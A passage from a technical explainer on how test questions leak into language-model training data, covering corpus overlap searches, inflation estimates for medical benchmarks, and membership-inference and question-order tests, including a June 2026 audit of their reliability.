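A simple formula turns these figures into an estimate of inflation. Let *s* be the share of questions that overlap, *A*₁ the accuracy on them and *A*₀ the accuracy on the rest. The overall score is *sA*₁ + (1 − *s*)*A*₀. If the overlapping questions had never leaked, and were as hard as the others, the model should have scored *A*₀ on all of them. Subtracting *A*₀ from the overall score leaves

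inflation = *s*(*A*₁ − *A*₀)

or the overlapping share times the accuracy gap. For MedMCQA, this is 21.4% of 4.6 points, or about 1 point. Using the ends of the confidence interval, the estimate runs from 0.3 to 1.6 points. For MedQA it is 0.06 points, because there were so few overlapping questions. College Medicine has the largest estimate, at 3.5 points, but its interval just includes zero.

MedMCQA was the only test with a statistically significant gap at 512 characters. If overlap has no effect and the nine tests are independent, there is still a 37% chance that at least one interval would exclude zero. The MedMCQA gap remained significant at 120 characters, but the two searches share most of their matches, so the second result adds little independent evidence. Singhal and colleagues write that only one gap was significant under the looser rule, but their figures also show a significant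 gap for Professional Medicine, of 10.1 points with an interval from 2.9 to 18.0. The formula gives an inflation of 5.5 points for that test.

The formula works only if the two groups of questions are equally hard, and they may not be. Teachers and websites tend to reprint questions about standard facts, which textbooks also cover well. A model would do better on these questions even without having seen them, so the gap would overstate the effect of the leak. Overlapping questions could also be harder than average, which would hide a real benefit. That may have happened in Medical Genetics, where almost half of the questions overlapped and the gap was slightly negative.

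Errors in the search have a more predictable effect, which is to make the gap look too small. If the rule misses copies, they stay in the supposedly clean group and inflate its score too. Matches without an answer also shrink the gap, because they add questions to the overlapping group that may have helped the model little. Singhal and colleagues note that counting only questions that appear with answers would lower the overlap but might widen the gap. They could not do this reliably because pages present answers in too many ways.

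There is also a kind of advantage that the formula cannot detect. Practice on other questions from the same bank can raise the score on both groups, and the subtraction then cancels it out. (Whether seeing a question actually causes a higher score is a matter for controlled experiments.)

The model answered 11 of the 12 overlapping MedQA questions correctly. Even if it got all 11 right only because of the leak, they would add less than 0.9 points to its score. This limit is firmer because it doesn't depend on how hard the questions are, but it covers only the copies that the search found. Under the 120-character rule, it rises to almost 10 points.

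### Searches of the open web

Google's corpus is private, but anyone can search the public collections that many other developers use, though their size makes this difficult. Xu and colleagues built a compressed, searchable index that takes up less than half the space of the original text. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on a single machine, then searched it for up to 1,000 questions from each of 24 benchmarks. The table shows the share of dirty questions for four of the benchmarks.

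| Benchmark | The Pile (2020) | DCLM-baseline (2022) | Common Crawl, January 2025 | Common Crawl, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.9% | 16.2% | 7.1% | 5.4% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| HLE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Pile is an older public training collection, and DCLM-baseline is a filtered selection from about a decade of web crawls. MMLU-Pro is a harder revision of MMLU. GPQA and HLE ("Humanity's Last Exam") consist of difficult questions that experts wrote for the benchmarks.

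The MMLU result agrees well with other searches. Li and colleagues found 29% of MMLU questions on web pages, including questions that appeared without an answer. In the Med-PaLM 2 search, the figure for the six medical subjects was 30%. These searches used different rules on different texts, so the agreement is partly luck, but roughly 30% seems a safe estimate of the share of questions with exact or nearly exact copies in a large corpus from the early 2020s.

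A single crawl contains fewer of the questions than DCLM-baseline does, and the share varies widely between crawls. For SQuAD, 2.7% of passages were dirty in the January 2025 crawl and 33.0% in the February one. Xu and colleagues attribute the high rates in DCLM-baseline to its larger size and to the fact that it is a high-quality selection from many years of crawls. A question missing from one crawl may still enter the dataset from one of the many others.

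The zeros for GPQA and HLE have different explanations. GPQA came out in 2023, after the first two collections, so they could not have contained it. By early 2025 a few of its 448 questions had leaked, with 4 in the January crawl and 9 in the February crawl. Xu and colleagues traced one example to a text that quoted the benchmark. HLE appeared only in January 2025, so these crawls had almost no time to pick it up. Its zero is more useful as a baseline for later crawls than as evidence that the questions will stay off the web.

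Most of the leaked questions appeared with their answers. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort all the leaked questions by what the matching document contained. The shares below are for all the benchmarks combined.

| What the document contained | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58.0% |
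| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| False match | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

One of their examples is a finance question from MMLU, which asks what would happen if a company gave its customers 60 days to pay instead of 30, after its competitors had done the same. A page in the January 2025 crawl has the same question with the same four options in the same order, followed by the letter of the correct one. A model that trained on this page could answer the question without knowing anything about credit policy. The 27.7% is an average over all of MMLU's subjects, so the rates for finance or law alone could be quite different.

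### How much exact searches miss

Xu and colleagues' search is sensitive even to capital letters, so it misses any question with small changes throughout. Yoneda and colleagues measured how many more questions a softer search finds. They searched FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages with 1.4 trillion tokens, for 2,564 questions from seven of the same benchmarks. Exact matching marked 338 questions (13.2%) as contaminated. The soft search added 36, and the researchers checked these by hand and found that 29 were genuine matches. In 18 of them the wording differed slightly, often only by a comma, and in the other 11 the corpus had the same problem with different numbers.

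One MMLU question is an unfinished sentence about how charges flow in direct current. The corpus contains that sentence almost word for word, including the ending that answers the question. The match might well come from an ordinary physics text, which shows how closely a short factual question can resemble the material it tests.

The soft search found only about 9% more contaminated questions than the exact one. Spiesberger and colleagues got a very different result when they searched for programming tasks in all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model. Every task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate in this data, as did 76% of the tasks from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The 13-gram rule removed 6.1% of the CodeForces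 duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates.

The two results are compatible, because the soft search finds text close to the original wording, while an embedding search can find the same task in completely different words. Programming exercises are also an extreme case, since there are a limited number of ways to set a beginner's task about lists and thousands of people have written one. Medical exams cover a limited set of classic presentations too, so many reworded versions of a typical question probably exist, but we can't estimate how many from the programming figures.

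Filters can also miss exact copies of test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets. The Olmo team filters its data for test questions and reports scores on ZebraLogic. The team has since corrected the mistake.

### Published case reports

Diagnostic cases used to test medical models also appear on the web. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) tested another medical version of PaLM 2 on 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, used under license. The journal publishes each case with its final diagnosis and an expert's discussion. The researchers kept the cases out of the fine-tuning data but suspected that some were in the pretraining data, either from the journal or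 from other sites that had reproduced them.

Under the 512-character rule, 51 of the cases (16.9%) had a match. No case from 2022 or 2023 matched, presumably because the corpus was older than these reports. The rule is much looser for case reports than for exam questions because the patient histories alone average about 6,800 characters. A page that quotes a single paragraph is enough for a match, even if that paragraph doesn't contain the diagnosis.

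McDuff and colleagues then compared the model's results on all the cases with its results on those without overlap. Its ten suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 59.1% of all cases and 55.4% of those without overlap. Its top suggestion was correct in 29.2% of all cases and 35.4% of those without overlap. They report 56 cases without overlap, but the percentages fit the 65 cases from 2022 onwards, so they seem to have compared cases by date. With so few cases, differences of 4 to 6 points in opposite directions are well within chance. The comparison shows no sign of inflation, but it could easily have missed a moderate amount.

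### Test questions in medical training sets

Researchers have also searched the material that developers collect specifically for medical models. One example comes from Marin, an open project that trains language models and publishes its experiments as they run. In *Medical Data Anneal*, Marin trained a general model on about 500 million tokens of medical questions and answers, going through them four times. The model's average score on six medical and biology subjects in MMLU rose from 59.9% to 72.1%, and its score on Professional Medicine rose from 55% to 79%.

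The team thought it more likely that the model had seen the test than that it had learned medicine. They compared each dataset with MMLU by looking for shared runs of 10 and 15 words. The overlap figures are presumably the share of MMLU questions with a match. MedMCQA had an overlap of 0.01 for 10-word runs and 0.00025 for 15-word runs, and most of its matches were stock phrases about the most appropriate next step. A collection named "all-processed" had overlaps of 0.195 and 0.132, and its matches included details of individual patients, such as the opening of a question about a 42-year-old man with malaise.

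After the team dealt with the contamination, the average fell to 60.3%, almost exactly where it had started. This fall is poor evidence that the whole gain came from leaked questions, because the average combines a sharp drop in biology, which the team could not explain, with scores in the other subjects that were still very high. The overlap itself is much better evidence of inflation, because the team confirmed it by reading the matches.

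The source of the leak, "all-processed", combines a family of medical question sets with a collection of online conversations between patients and doctors, according to *medical QA*, a page that describes the dataset. A developer who downloads such a bundle may not know which exams went into it. *MedPsy* used only official training splits but still found overlaps. Some of MedQA's training questions were also in the test set of MedXpertQA, a newer and harder medical benchmark, and some of MedMCQA's were in the test set of AfriMedQA, which covers medicine in African countries. Excluding the matching test questions barely changed the scores and did not change the ranking of the models.

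Even when only a small share of the training data overlaps with a test, it can cover much of that test. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues removed only 0.7% of their medical training examples for overlap, but 2,856 of these matched MedMCQA questions. The MedMCQA test that they use has 4,183 questions, so before the removal the training pool contained up to about two thirds of the test, or less if several examples matched the same question. Another 1,000 examples matched PubMedQA, which has 1,000 questions with expert labels, so the pool probably included all of them. Nearly all the matches were in question sets that the team had downloaded, and only 84 were in the three sets that a language model had written.

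*FLUX* (2026) checked about 62 million web documents against nine benchmarks and found matches in 243, or 0.0004%, which it calls negligible. Those documents contained 322 matches with MMLU, equal to about 2% of its questions if each match is a different question. The share of a benchmark's questions that appear in the corpus is the useful figure for judging a score, even when few documents contain them.

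At least one medical training set has little overlap with test questions. *MedAgent-R1* reports an 8-gram overlap of 0.08% to 0.24% between its training data and four medical benchmarks. Removing the four suspicious pairs that were more than generic phrasing did not change the results.

### What domain filtering changes

None of these searches covers a web crawl filtered for medicine, law or finance, so the effect of filtering has to be estimated. A filter that favours exam questions makes them more common in the data it keeps. The *FLUX* search found MMLU questions in 117 of 62 million documents, or one in 530,000. Suppose a medical filter keeps 1% of a crawl but 90% of its medical exam pages, making those pages 90 times as common. If it also kept 90% of the 117 documents, about 105 would remain among 620,000, or one in 5,900.

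Filtering a crawl cannot add test questions to it, so if 20% of MedMCQA was in the crawl, at most 20% is in the filtered version. The share stays about the same or falls slightly, because filtering removes only a few questions. For example, a question that appears on three separate pages has a 99.9% chance of surviving a filter that independently keeps each page with a probability of 90%. The general model that the developers start from may already have been trained on the same crawl, in which case further training on the filtered part mostly repeats questions from the earlier training.

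Deliberately crawling exam preparation sites can bring in questions that a general crawl missed. In the Med-PaLM 2 search, only 0.9% of MedQA's questions had a long exact match in a very large general corpus, but Jin and colleagues had collected all of MedQA's questions from three websites a few years earlier. A developer who crawls the same sites could collect most of the benchmark, and the low match rate in the general corpus would not indicate this risk.

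## Tests based on the probabilities a model assigns

Most developers of specialist models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it for exam questions. Many publish the model, however, and anyone who runs it can read the probability it assigns to each token of a text. Training raises these probabilities for texts in the training data, so a question with unusually high probabilities may have been among them. Inferring from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given text is called membership inference. The tests below need token probabilities, so they are hard to apply to a chatbot that returns only its answers.

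### Scoring one question at a time

The simplest test uses the model's loss, which is the average negative log-likelihood of the tokens in a text. For a text with *N* tokens *x*₁ to *x*_N,

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | all earlier tokens)

A test based on loss assumes that texts from the training data have a lower loss than other texts, but predictable texts also have a low loss. Any model trained on a few medical exams will assign a high probability to "Which of the following drugs most likely caused his symptoms?", whether or not that particular exam question was in its training data.

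Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed Min-K%, which ignores the easy tokens. It keeps only the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their log-likelihoods:

Min-K% = (1/*E*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | all earlier tokens), summed over the *E* least likely tokens

The assumption is that an unseen text usually contains a few very surprising words and a familiar one does not. A *k* of 20 worked best in a small trial. If the made-up gout question has 60 tokens, the score is then the average over the 12 least likely, which might include the patient's age and the three-week interval.

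A low probability can also mean that many continuations were possible. Before the patient's age, a model might spread its probability over 60 different numbers, so even the right one gets little. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, therefore compare each token with the alternatives:

token score = (log *p*(*xᵢ* | all earlier tokens) − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* is the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary at that position, weighted by the model's probabilities, and *σ* is the standard deviation. The final score is again the average over the lowest *k*%.

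Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens and the actual next token has a probability of 0.2. If the other nine share the rest equally, the actual token is the most probable and its Min-K%++ score is 2.0. If one other token has a probability of 0.72 and the remaining eight have 0.01 each, the score is −0.6. Min-K% would treat the two cases alike. Min-K%++ assumes that training makes the actual token more probable than its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues derive this for continuous data such as pixel values and extend it to words by analogy.

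### Old articles and new articles

Researchers usually report how well such a score works as an AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on Wikipedia articles about events, using articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from 2023 onwards as unseen ones. The average AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the loss. Detection was easier with longer texts and larger models, so it is probably harder for exam questions, many of which are a single sentence. On the same kind of data, Min-K%++ improved on the AUC of Min-K% by 0.06 to 0.10.

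But old and new articles differ in more than whether a model was trained on them. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on Wikipedia articles from a single period, some in the training data of the Pythia models and some not, and the AUC of Min-K% fell to about 0.5. It then compared old and new articles that Pythia had never been trained on. The AUC was 0.7, so Min-K% was distinguishing the articles by date.

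Later studies confirm that this confusion is widespread. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, point to "blind" methods that never query the model and beat published tests on the same data using only differences between the texts. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, matched training texts and unseen texts for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. In tests on the open OLMo 2 models, the average AUC was 0.65 for the loss, 0.66 for Min-K% and 0.56 for Min-K%++. The best simple method, which compares the loss with how far a standard program can compress the text, reached 0.68. Detection was easiest for curated maths problems. Medical exam questions might be similarly easy to detect, but none of the nine kinds of text tested was medical.

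An AUC of 0.68 is of little use for deciding whether one question has leaked. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's questions are in the training data, and the tester sets the threshold to flag only 5% of the unseen ones. If the scores of leaked and unseen questions follow bell curves of equal width, the method catches about 16% of the leaked questions, and more than half of the questions it flags are false alarms. Rewording makes detection harder. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), paraphrasing the texts lowered the average AUC of Min-K% by about 4 to 5 points at the two shortest text lengths.

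### Pooling weak signals

A signal too weak to be useful for a single question can still be informative when averaged over a thousand. Suppose training shifts the average score by a tenth of a standard deviation, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.53. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 24% of the time with 100 texts in each group, and about 1% of the time with 1,000.

LLM Dataset Inference, a method by Maini and colleagues, uses this effect to test a whole dataset. The tester needs a suspect set, which may have been in the training data, and a comparison set, which certainly was not.

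1. Split both sets at random into halves A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in the A halves, including the loss, Min-K% and the change in loss after adding typos or swapping in synonyms.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts 0 for suspect texts and 1 for comparison texts. It gives more weight to the scores that separate the two sets, which vary from one kind of text to another.
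4. Apply the regression to the B halves and use a one-sided t-test to check whether the suspect texts have a lower average.

The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the suspect set. The t-test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if that hypothesis is true, and a value below 0.1 counts as a detection. Maini and colleagues tried the method on 20 parts of the Pile, using training texts and matching unseen texts from each. It detected the training texts in all 20 and gave no false positives when they compared unseen texts with each other.

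The comparison set must come from the same distribution as the suspect set, so that the two differ only by chance, and it must have stayed private. Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could use unpublished drafts of a book. The equivalent for exams would be unpublished questions by the same writers, which an exam board or a preparation company may have but an outside researcher usually does not. The researcher could instead compare a benchmark's training split with its test split, but this only works if the test split has not leaked, which is often in doubt. If the model has seen both splits, the difference between them may disappear.

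Pooling also amplifies any other difference between the two sets. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) divided one blogger's posts at random into groups. They fine-tuned a model on one group and tested whether it had also trained on a second, using a third for comparison. The model had trained on neither the second nor the third, but Dataset Inference gave a false positive, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Each post had its own topic and vocabulary, so even randomly divided groups differed enough to cause the error. Exam banks have a similar structure, because several questions can share a patient description or a writer's habits.

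### Generating the comparison set

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, Zhao and colleagues' solution, generates the comparison set. They cut the suspect texts into snippets of up to 64 tokens, shuffle them and fine-tune a language model on some of them. They split each remaining snippet into a beginning and an ending, and the fine-tuned model writes a new ending for each beginning. The original endings become the suspect set and the generated ones the comparison set.

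Generated text is never quite like the original, so the method has to measure that difference and subtract it. Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to tell original endings from generated ones. The text classifier, *c*_text, sees only the words. The combined classifier, *c*_comb, also sees membership scores from the model under test. Each gives the probability that an ending is generated. For every pair of endings, the tester computes

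*D* = [*c*_comb(generated) − *c*_comb(original)] − [*c*_text(generated) − *c*_text(original)]

If the text classifier gives 0.55 and 0.45 to a pair and the combined classifier gives 0.60 and 0.42, then *D* is 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08. A t-test checks whether the average of *D* is above zero. The test assumes that the text classifier captures everything artificial about the generated endings, so any further advantage must come from the model having trained on the originals.

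In Zhao and colleagues' tests on 16 parts of the Pile, all the training texts had p-values below 0.05 and all the unseen texts had higher ones. But four of the unseen sets, including the legal texts, had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been wrongly counted as training data at the threshold of 0.1 used for the original method.

### Adding an example from the same dataset

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) needs no comparison set. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that an in-context example usually helps a model with unfamiliar material by showing the style and vocabulary to expect. If the model already knows the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt what it has memorized.

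The tester computes the average log-likelihood per token of each question alone, and again with another question from the same dataset placed in front. The change for question *x* is

Δ(*x*) = log-likelihood with the example − log-likelihood alone

and the CoDeC score is the share of questions for which Δ(*x*) is negative. In the standard procedure, the tester leaves out the first ten tokens, where the switch between texts has its effect, and averages Δ over five random choices of example. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning of contamination, a score below 60% as no evidence of it, and anything in between as unclear.

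The table shows a made-up test with six exam questions.

| Question | Alone | With an example | Change | Negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.10 | −2.16 | −0.06 | Yes |
| 2 | −1.42 | −1.50 | −0.08 | Yes |
| 3 | −1.85 | −1.87 | −0.02 | Yes |
| 4 | −2.31 | −1.71 | +0.60 | No |
| 5 | −0.96 | −1.07 | −0.11 | Yes |
| 6 | −1.63 | −1.68 | −0.05 | Yes |

The score is 5/6, or 83%, which is above the warning level. The average change is slightly positive because question 4 gained so much, but CoDeC counts only the direction of each change. Six questions are far too few in practice. Zawalski and colleagues consider 100 enough for a stable score, but even with 100 questions, a score of 83% would have a 95% margin of about 7 points either way, which extends into the unclear range.

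CoDeC almost perfectly separated datasets that models had trained on from datasets published later, with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. However, the two groups contained quite different kinds of text, such as Wikipedia and code in the first and recent benchmarks and news in the second. Telling leaked exam questions from unseen ones in the same bank is much harder.

Zawalski and colleagues say that CoDeC is not designed to tell whether a model was trained on particular questions. Fine-tuning a model on part of MMLU also produced high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had not seen. A medical model could therefore get a high score just because it was trained on other questions from the same bank. Adding formatting labels such as "Question:" can also lower the score of a dataset that was in the training data. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, scored above 99% on every dataset because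 it kept predicting the end of the text and the start of a chat.

### The June 2026 audit

The developers of these methods tested them mainly on large collections with well-documented training data. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert tested three of them on material the size of a benchmark in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (June 2026). They used 25 models: four Pythia models, three versions of OLMo 2, seven medical models and eleven Polish ones. Of 335 evaluations, 201 (60%) gave the right answer. The table adds up the results by method, with unclear CoDeC scores counted as wrong, as in the paper.

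| Models | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical | 18 of 28 | not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish | 47 of 66 | not tested | 35 of 66 |
| All | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

These totals make the methods look better than they are, because most of the datasets were not in the models' documented training data. Always answering "not trained on" would have been right 220 times out of 335, according to the audit's labels. LLM Dataset Inference did somewhat better than this, and the other two methods did worse.

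The medical part of the audit covers two sizes each of MedGemma, Meditron3 and Meerkat, plus Neeto-1.0. According to the audit, all seven models were trained on the training splits of MedQA and MedMCQA. LLM Dataset Inference did not detect the MedQA training split in any model, with p-values from 0.17 to 0.99. It detected the MedMCQA training split in four models, but not in the smaller MedGemma, the larger Meerkat or Neeto-1.0. It did not detect any test split.

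The method found no contamination in either split of MedQA for any model. Its result for the test split is therefore uninformative, because it also failed to detect questions that the developers deliberately used for training.

The MedMCQA result looks better, but MedMCQA's splits come from different exams, and that difference alone could produce a detection. The method found nothing on MedQA, whose random split removes most of that difference. The audit includes no medical model known not to have trained on MedMCQA, so it can't show whether training or the difference between exams explains the result.

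CoDeC did not clearly detect the MedQA training split in any medical model. The smaller Meerkat scored highest, at 71%. Both MedGemma models scored zero, which means that an example helped on practically every question. Neeto scored 52% on the training split and 51% on the test split.

### Distribution shift

According to the audit, the failures have two causes. The first is distribution shift, a systematic difference between the suspect set and the comparison set. LLM Dataset Inference correctly detected the training split of GSM8K in all three OLMo 2 models. It also reported detections for the training splits of MMLU and DROP (a reading test), although OLMo 2's documentation does not list them as training data. Such a difference can be large. MMLU's main training set, for example, consists of questions from other benchmarks.

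LLM Dataset Inference detected one set of alignment data, used to adjust a model's behaviour to people's preferences, in all eleven Polish models. Five of these were base models that had not yet reached the alignment stage. Only three of the eleven detections were correct according to the audit's labels.

Excluding Pythia, the method reported 25 detections, of which 11 were right and 14 were wrong. All 14 errors involved a training split that the model had not been trained on. A detection on a benchmark's training split is therefore weak evidence unless someone has first shown that the method detects nothing in a similar model that never trained on that split.

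### Small size

The second cause is a shortage of text, which affects Post-Hoc Dataset Inference most. Zarzecki and colleagues tested it with 2,000 texts from each of four parts of the Pile. This was too little text for the fine-tuned model to learn from, so the endings it generated were easy to recognize. The text classifier alone separated them from the original endings with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.90, and adding membership scores barely helped. Only 12 of the 32 results were correct, while always answering "no" would have given 16.

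They then repeated the test with the endings Zhao and colleagues released, which came from a model fine-tuned on nearly all of each part. The text classifier's AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct results rose to 23 of 32.

| Part of the Pile | Correct with 2,000 texts | Correct at full scale |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| European Parliament | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
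| Hacker News | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Stack Exchange | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| All | 12 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

Even at full scale, the method detected no training on the web pages or Stack Exchange in any of the four models, though Zhao and colleagues had detected both in a Pythia model of a different size. The two runs may also have differed in more than the amount of text. The endings generated in the audit's small run were 128 tokens long, whereas Zhao and colleagues had kept whole snippets to 64 because shorter text is easier to imitate. The small run might have gone better with shorter endings.

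MedQA's test split is smaller than the sets on which the method failed. MedMCQA's training split might be large enough, but the audit did not apply the method to it. LLM Dataset Inference also has little power to detect a weak signal in a benchmark with only a few hundred questions. Zarzecki and colleagues ran all the methods with default settings, and their version of LLM Dataset Inference seems to have pooled four membership scores instead of 52. Careful tuning might detect some of the contamination they missed.

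### What the audit counts as the truth

To judge whether a contamination test's answer was right, Zarzecki and colleagues relied on documentation of what each model had trained on. They counted a split as training data if the developers had used it for training and as unseen if the developers had reserved it for evaluation. This method does not account for copies that may have been in the general pretraining data. The medical models build on general models such as Llama and Gemma, whose pretraining data are not public. If those data included copies of the MedMCQA test questions, some of the answers that the audit counts as correct actually missed contamination.

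This problem probably affects MMLU, which Zarzecki and colleagues treat as entirely unseen by OLMo 2. OLMo 2's pretraining data include web text from DCLM-baseline, as *OLMo-Detect* describes, and Xu and colleagues found 27.7% of the MMLU questions they searched for in that collection. OLMo 2 may have used only part of the collection, but that part probably included some of those questions. All three methods found no contamination from the MMLU test split in any of the three versions of OLMo 2, so nine of the audit's 201 correct answers are doubtful, because they show only that the methods agreed with the documentation.

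Commercial models have no documentation to check the results against. Zarzecki and colleagues also tested Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, and found that Gemma 3 had the lowest CoDeC scores and was the only family without a detection on GSM8K's training split. They infer that Google probably did not train it on those problems. The medical results make this inference risky, because MedGemma is built on Gemma 3 and scored zero on questions it had trained on, so low scores may be typical of the family.

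### Disclosure instead of detection

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that disclosure of training data is still the most reliable basis for claims about contamination, with statistical tests as supporting evidence. They recommend LLM Dataset Inference only where a well-matched, unseen comparison set exists, and CoDeC only for comparing many models on the same dataset to find outliers. For specialist benchmarks, developers would need to disclose the general model's pretraining data as well as the medical or legal text added later. A list of fine-tuning datasets would not resolve the doubt about MMLU and MedMCQA.

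The researchers who developed the methods do not seem to have replied to the audit directly. But Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic, who helped develop Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, concede some of the same weaknesses in a paper from the same month, *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, written with Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026). They write that suitable comparison sets are often unavailable and that generated ones still differ from the originals.

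Their alternative uses random strings that already occur in the suspect text, such as shortened web addresses or the long codes that identify versions of a program. A tester can generate any number of fake strings in the same format. A model that was not trained on the real strings should, on average, assign them about the same probability as the fakes. If it consistently assigns the real ones a higher probability over many strings, that is good evidence of training, because there is no distribution shift that could explain the difference. The method works well for code and web forums, but it can't be applied to a question about a man with gout unless the page around the question happens to include such a string.

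## Tests based on question order and remembered wording

Dataset inference needs unseen questions of the same kind for comparison, and outside researchers seldom have them. Tests based on question order don't need them. The order of questions in a benchmark file is often arbitrary, so a model that assigns question 412 a higher probability after question 411 than after other questions has probably been trained on the file. Other tests check whether a model can fill in missing parts of a question from memory, and they work even on chatbots that return only text.

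### Published order and shuffled order

The order test comes from Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. It applies to datasets that are exchangeable, which means that the order of the questions carries no information and any other order would have been just as likely. The tester joins the questions into one long text in the published order and computes its log-likelihood, then does the same for *m* random shuffles. If *k* of the shuffles are at least as probable as the published order,

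*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *m*)

If a model never saw the dataset, nothing in its training favors the published order, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Training on the file should bring the p-value close to 0.

Suppose a file has five questions, A to E, each with a log-likelihood of −100. For a model that trained on the file, a question's log-likelihood rises by 2 whenever it directly follows the question that comes before it in the file.

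| Order | Familiar pairs | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D E (published) | 4 | −492 |
| B C D E A | 3 | −494 |
| C D A B E | 2 | −496 |
| D B C A E | 1 | −498 |
| E C A D B | 0 | −500 |

The published order of the five questions scores higher than all four shuffles, but with only four shuffles the p-value is 1/5, or 0.2. If the tester tried all 119 other orders and the published one still scored highest, the p-value would fall to 1/120, or 0.008. A file of three questions has only six orders, so its p-value could never fall below 1/6, or about 0.17.

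Real benchmarks have more than enough possible question orders for this kind of test, but the test is weaker when there are fewer questions. If pairs of neighbouring questions are roughly independent, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the noise grows only with its square root. A 100-question MMLU subject would then give about a third of the signal-to-noise ratio of a 1,000-question file that the model has memorised equally well.

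The basic test is also expensive, because the model has to process the whole dataset again for every shuffle. With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't go below about 0.01, however clear the signal. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a version that cuts the file into consecutive blocks and shuffles the questions only within each block. For each block, the tester computes

*s* = log-likelihood in published order − average log-likelihood when shuffled

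and a one-sided t-test checks whether the average of *s* is above zero. If the five questions above were one block, the average over all 120 orders would be −498.4, so *s* would be 6.4. The published order no longer has to beat nearly every shuffle, as long as it does better than average in most blocks.

### How many copies the test needs

To find out what the test can detect, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The planted text made up less than 0.1% of about 20 billion tokens. Each test set appeared 1, 10, 50 or 100 times. In the training data for a second model, the test sets appeared 1, 2, 4 or 7 times.

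| Copies in the training data | Result of the block version |
|---|---|
| 1 | No reliable detection (p-values of 0.16 to 0.48 in the first model) |
| 2 to 7 | Some test sets detected from two copies, with a threshold at about four |
| 10 | All three test sets detected (p-values of 0.00000000002 or less) |
| 50 or 100 | All four test sets detected (p-values too small to tell from zero) |

A single copy of the benchmark leaves too weak a memory of the question order for the test to detect, at least in a model of this size. Larger models memorize more, so the test might work on them after fewer copies. Specialized pretraining could also expose a model to the benchmark enough times for detection, because it repeatedly passes over the domain corpus.

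All of these copies kept the published order, and the test's dependence on that order is its most important limit for benchmarks built from public question banks. A model that reads MedQA's questions on a preparation site sees them in the site's order. Jin and colleagues split the questions at random, so the order of the MedQA test file is unrelated to the site's order. The model could know every question and answer and still pass the order test, as it could if a developer shuffled the questions before training. A positive result points to a copy of the benchmark file itself, but a negative result is almost no evidence about whether the model trained on the source websites.

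### When the order is not arbitrary

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the dataset is exchangeable. A file breaks this condition if it numbers its questions or groups questions about the same passage. When questions are grouped, any competent model can predict the second question about a passage more easily right after the first. Oren and colleagues checked MMLU for this problem using two models that could not have trained on it: GPT-2 XL, which is older than the benchmark, and BioMedLM, which was trained only on PubMed.

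The check mattered most for medicine. On MMLU's Professional Medicine section, Llama 2 and the small Pythia model both had a p-value of 0.001, which on its own would look like good evidence of contamination. But GPT-2 XL had 0.002, and BioMedLM's p-value was too small to tell from zero, so the section's order must contain some structure, perhaps because similar cases are next to each other. GPT-2 XL also had a p-value of 0.004 on Clinical Knowledge.

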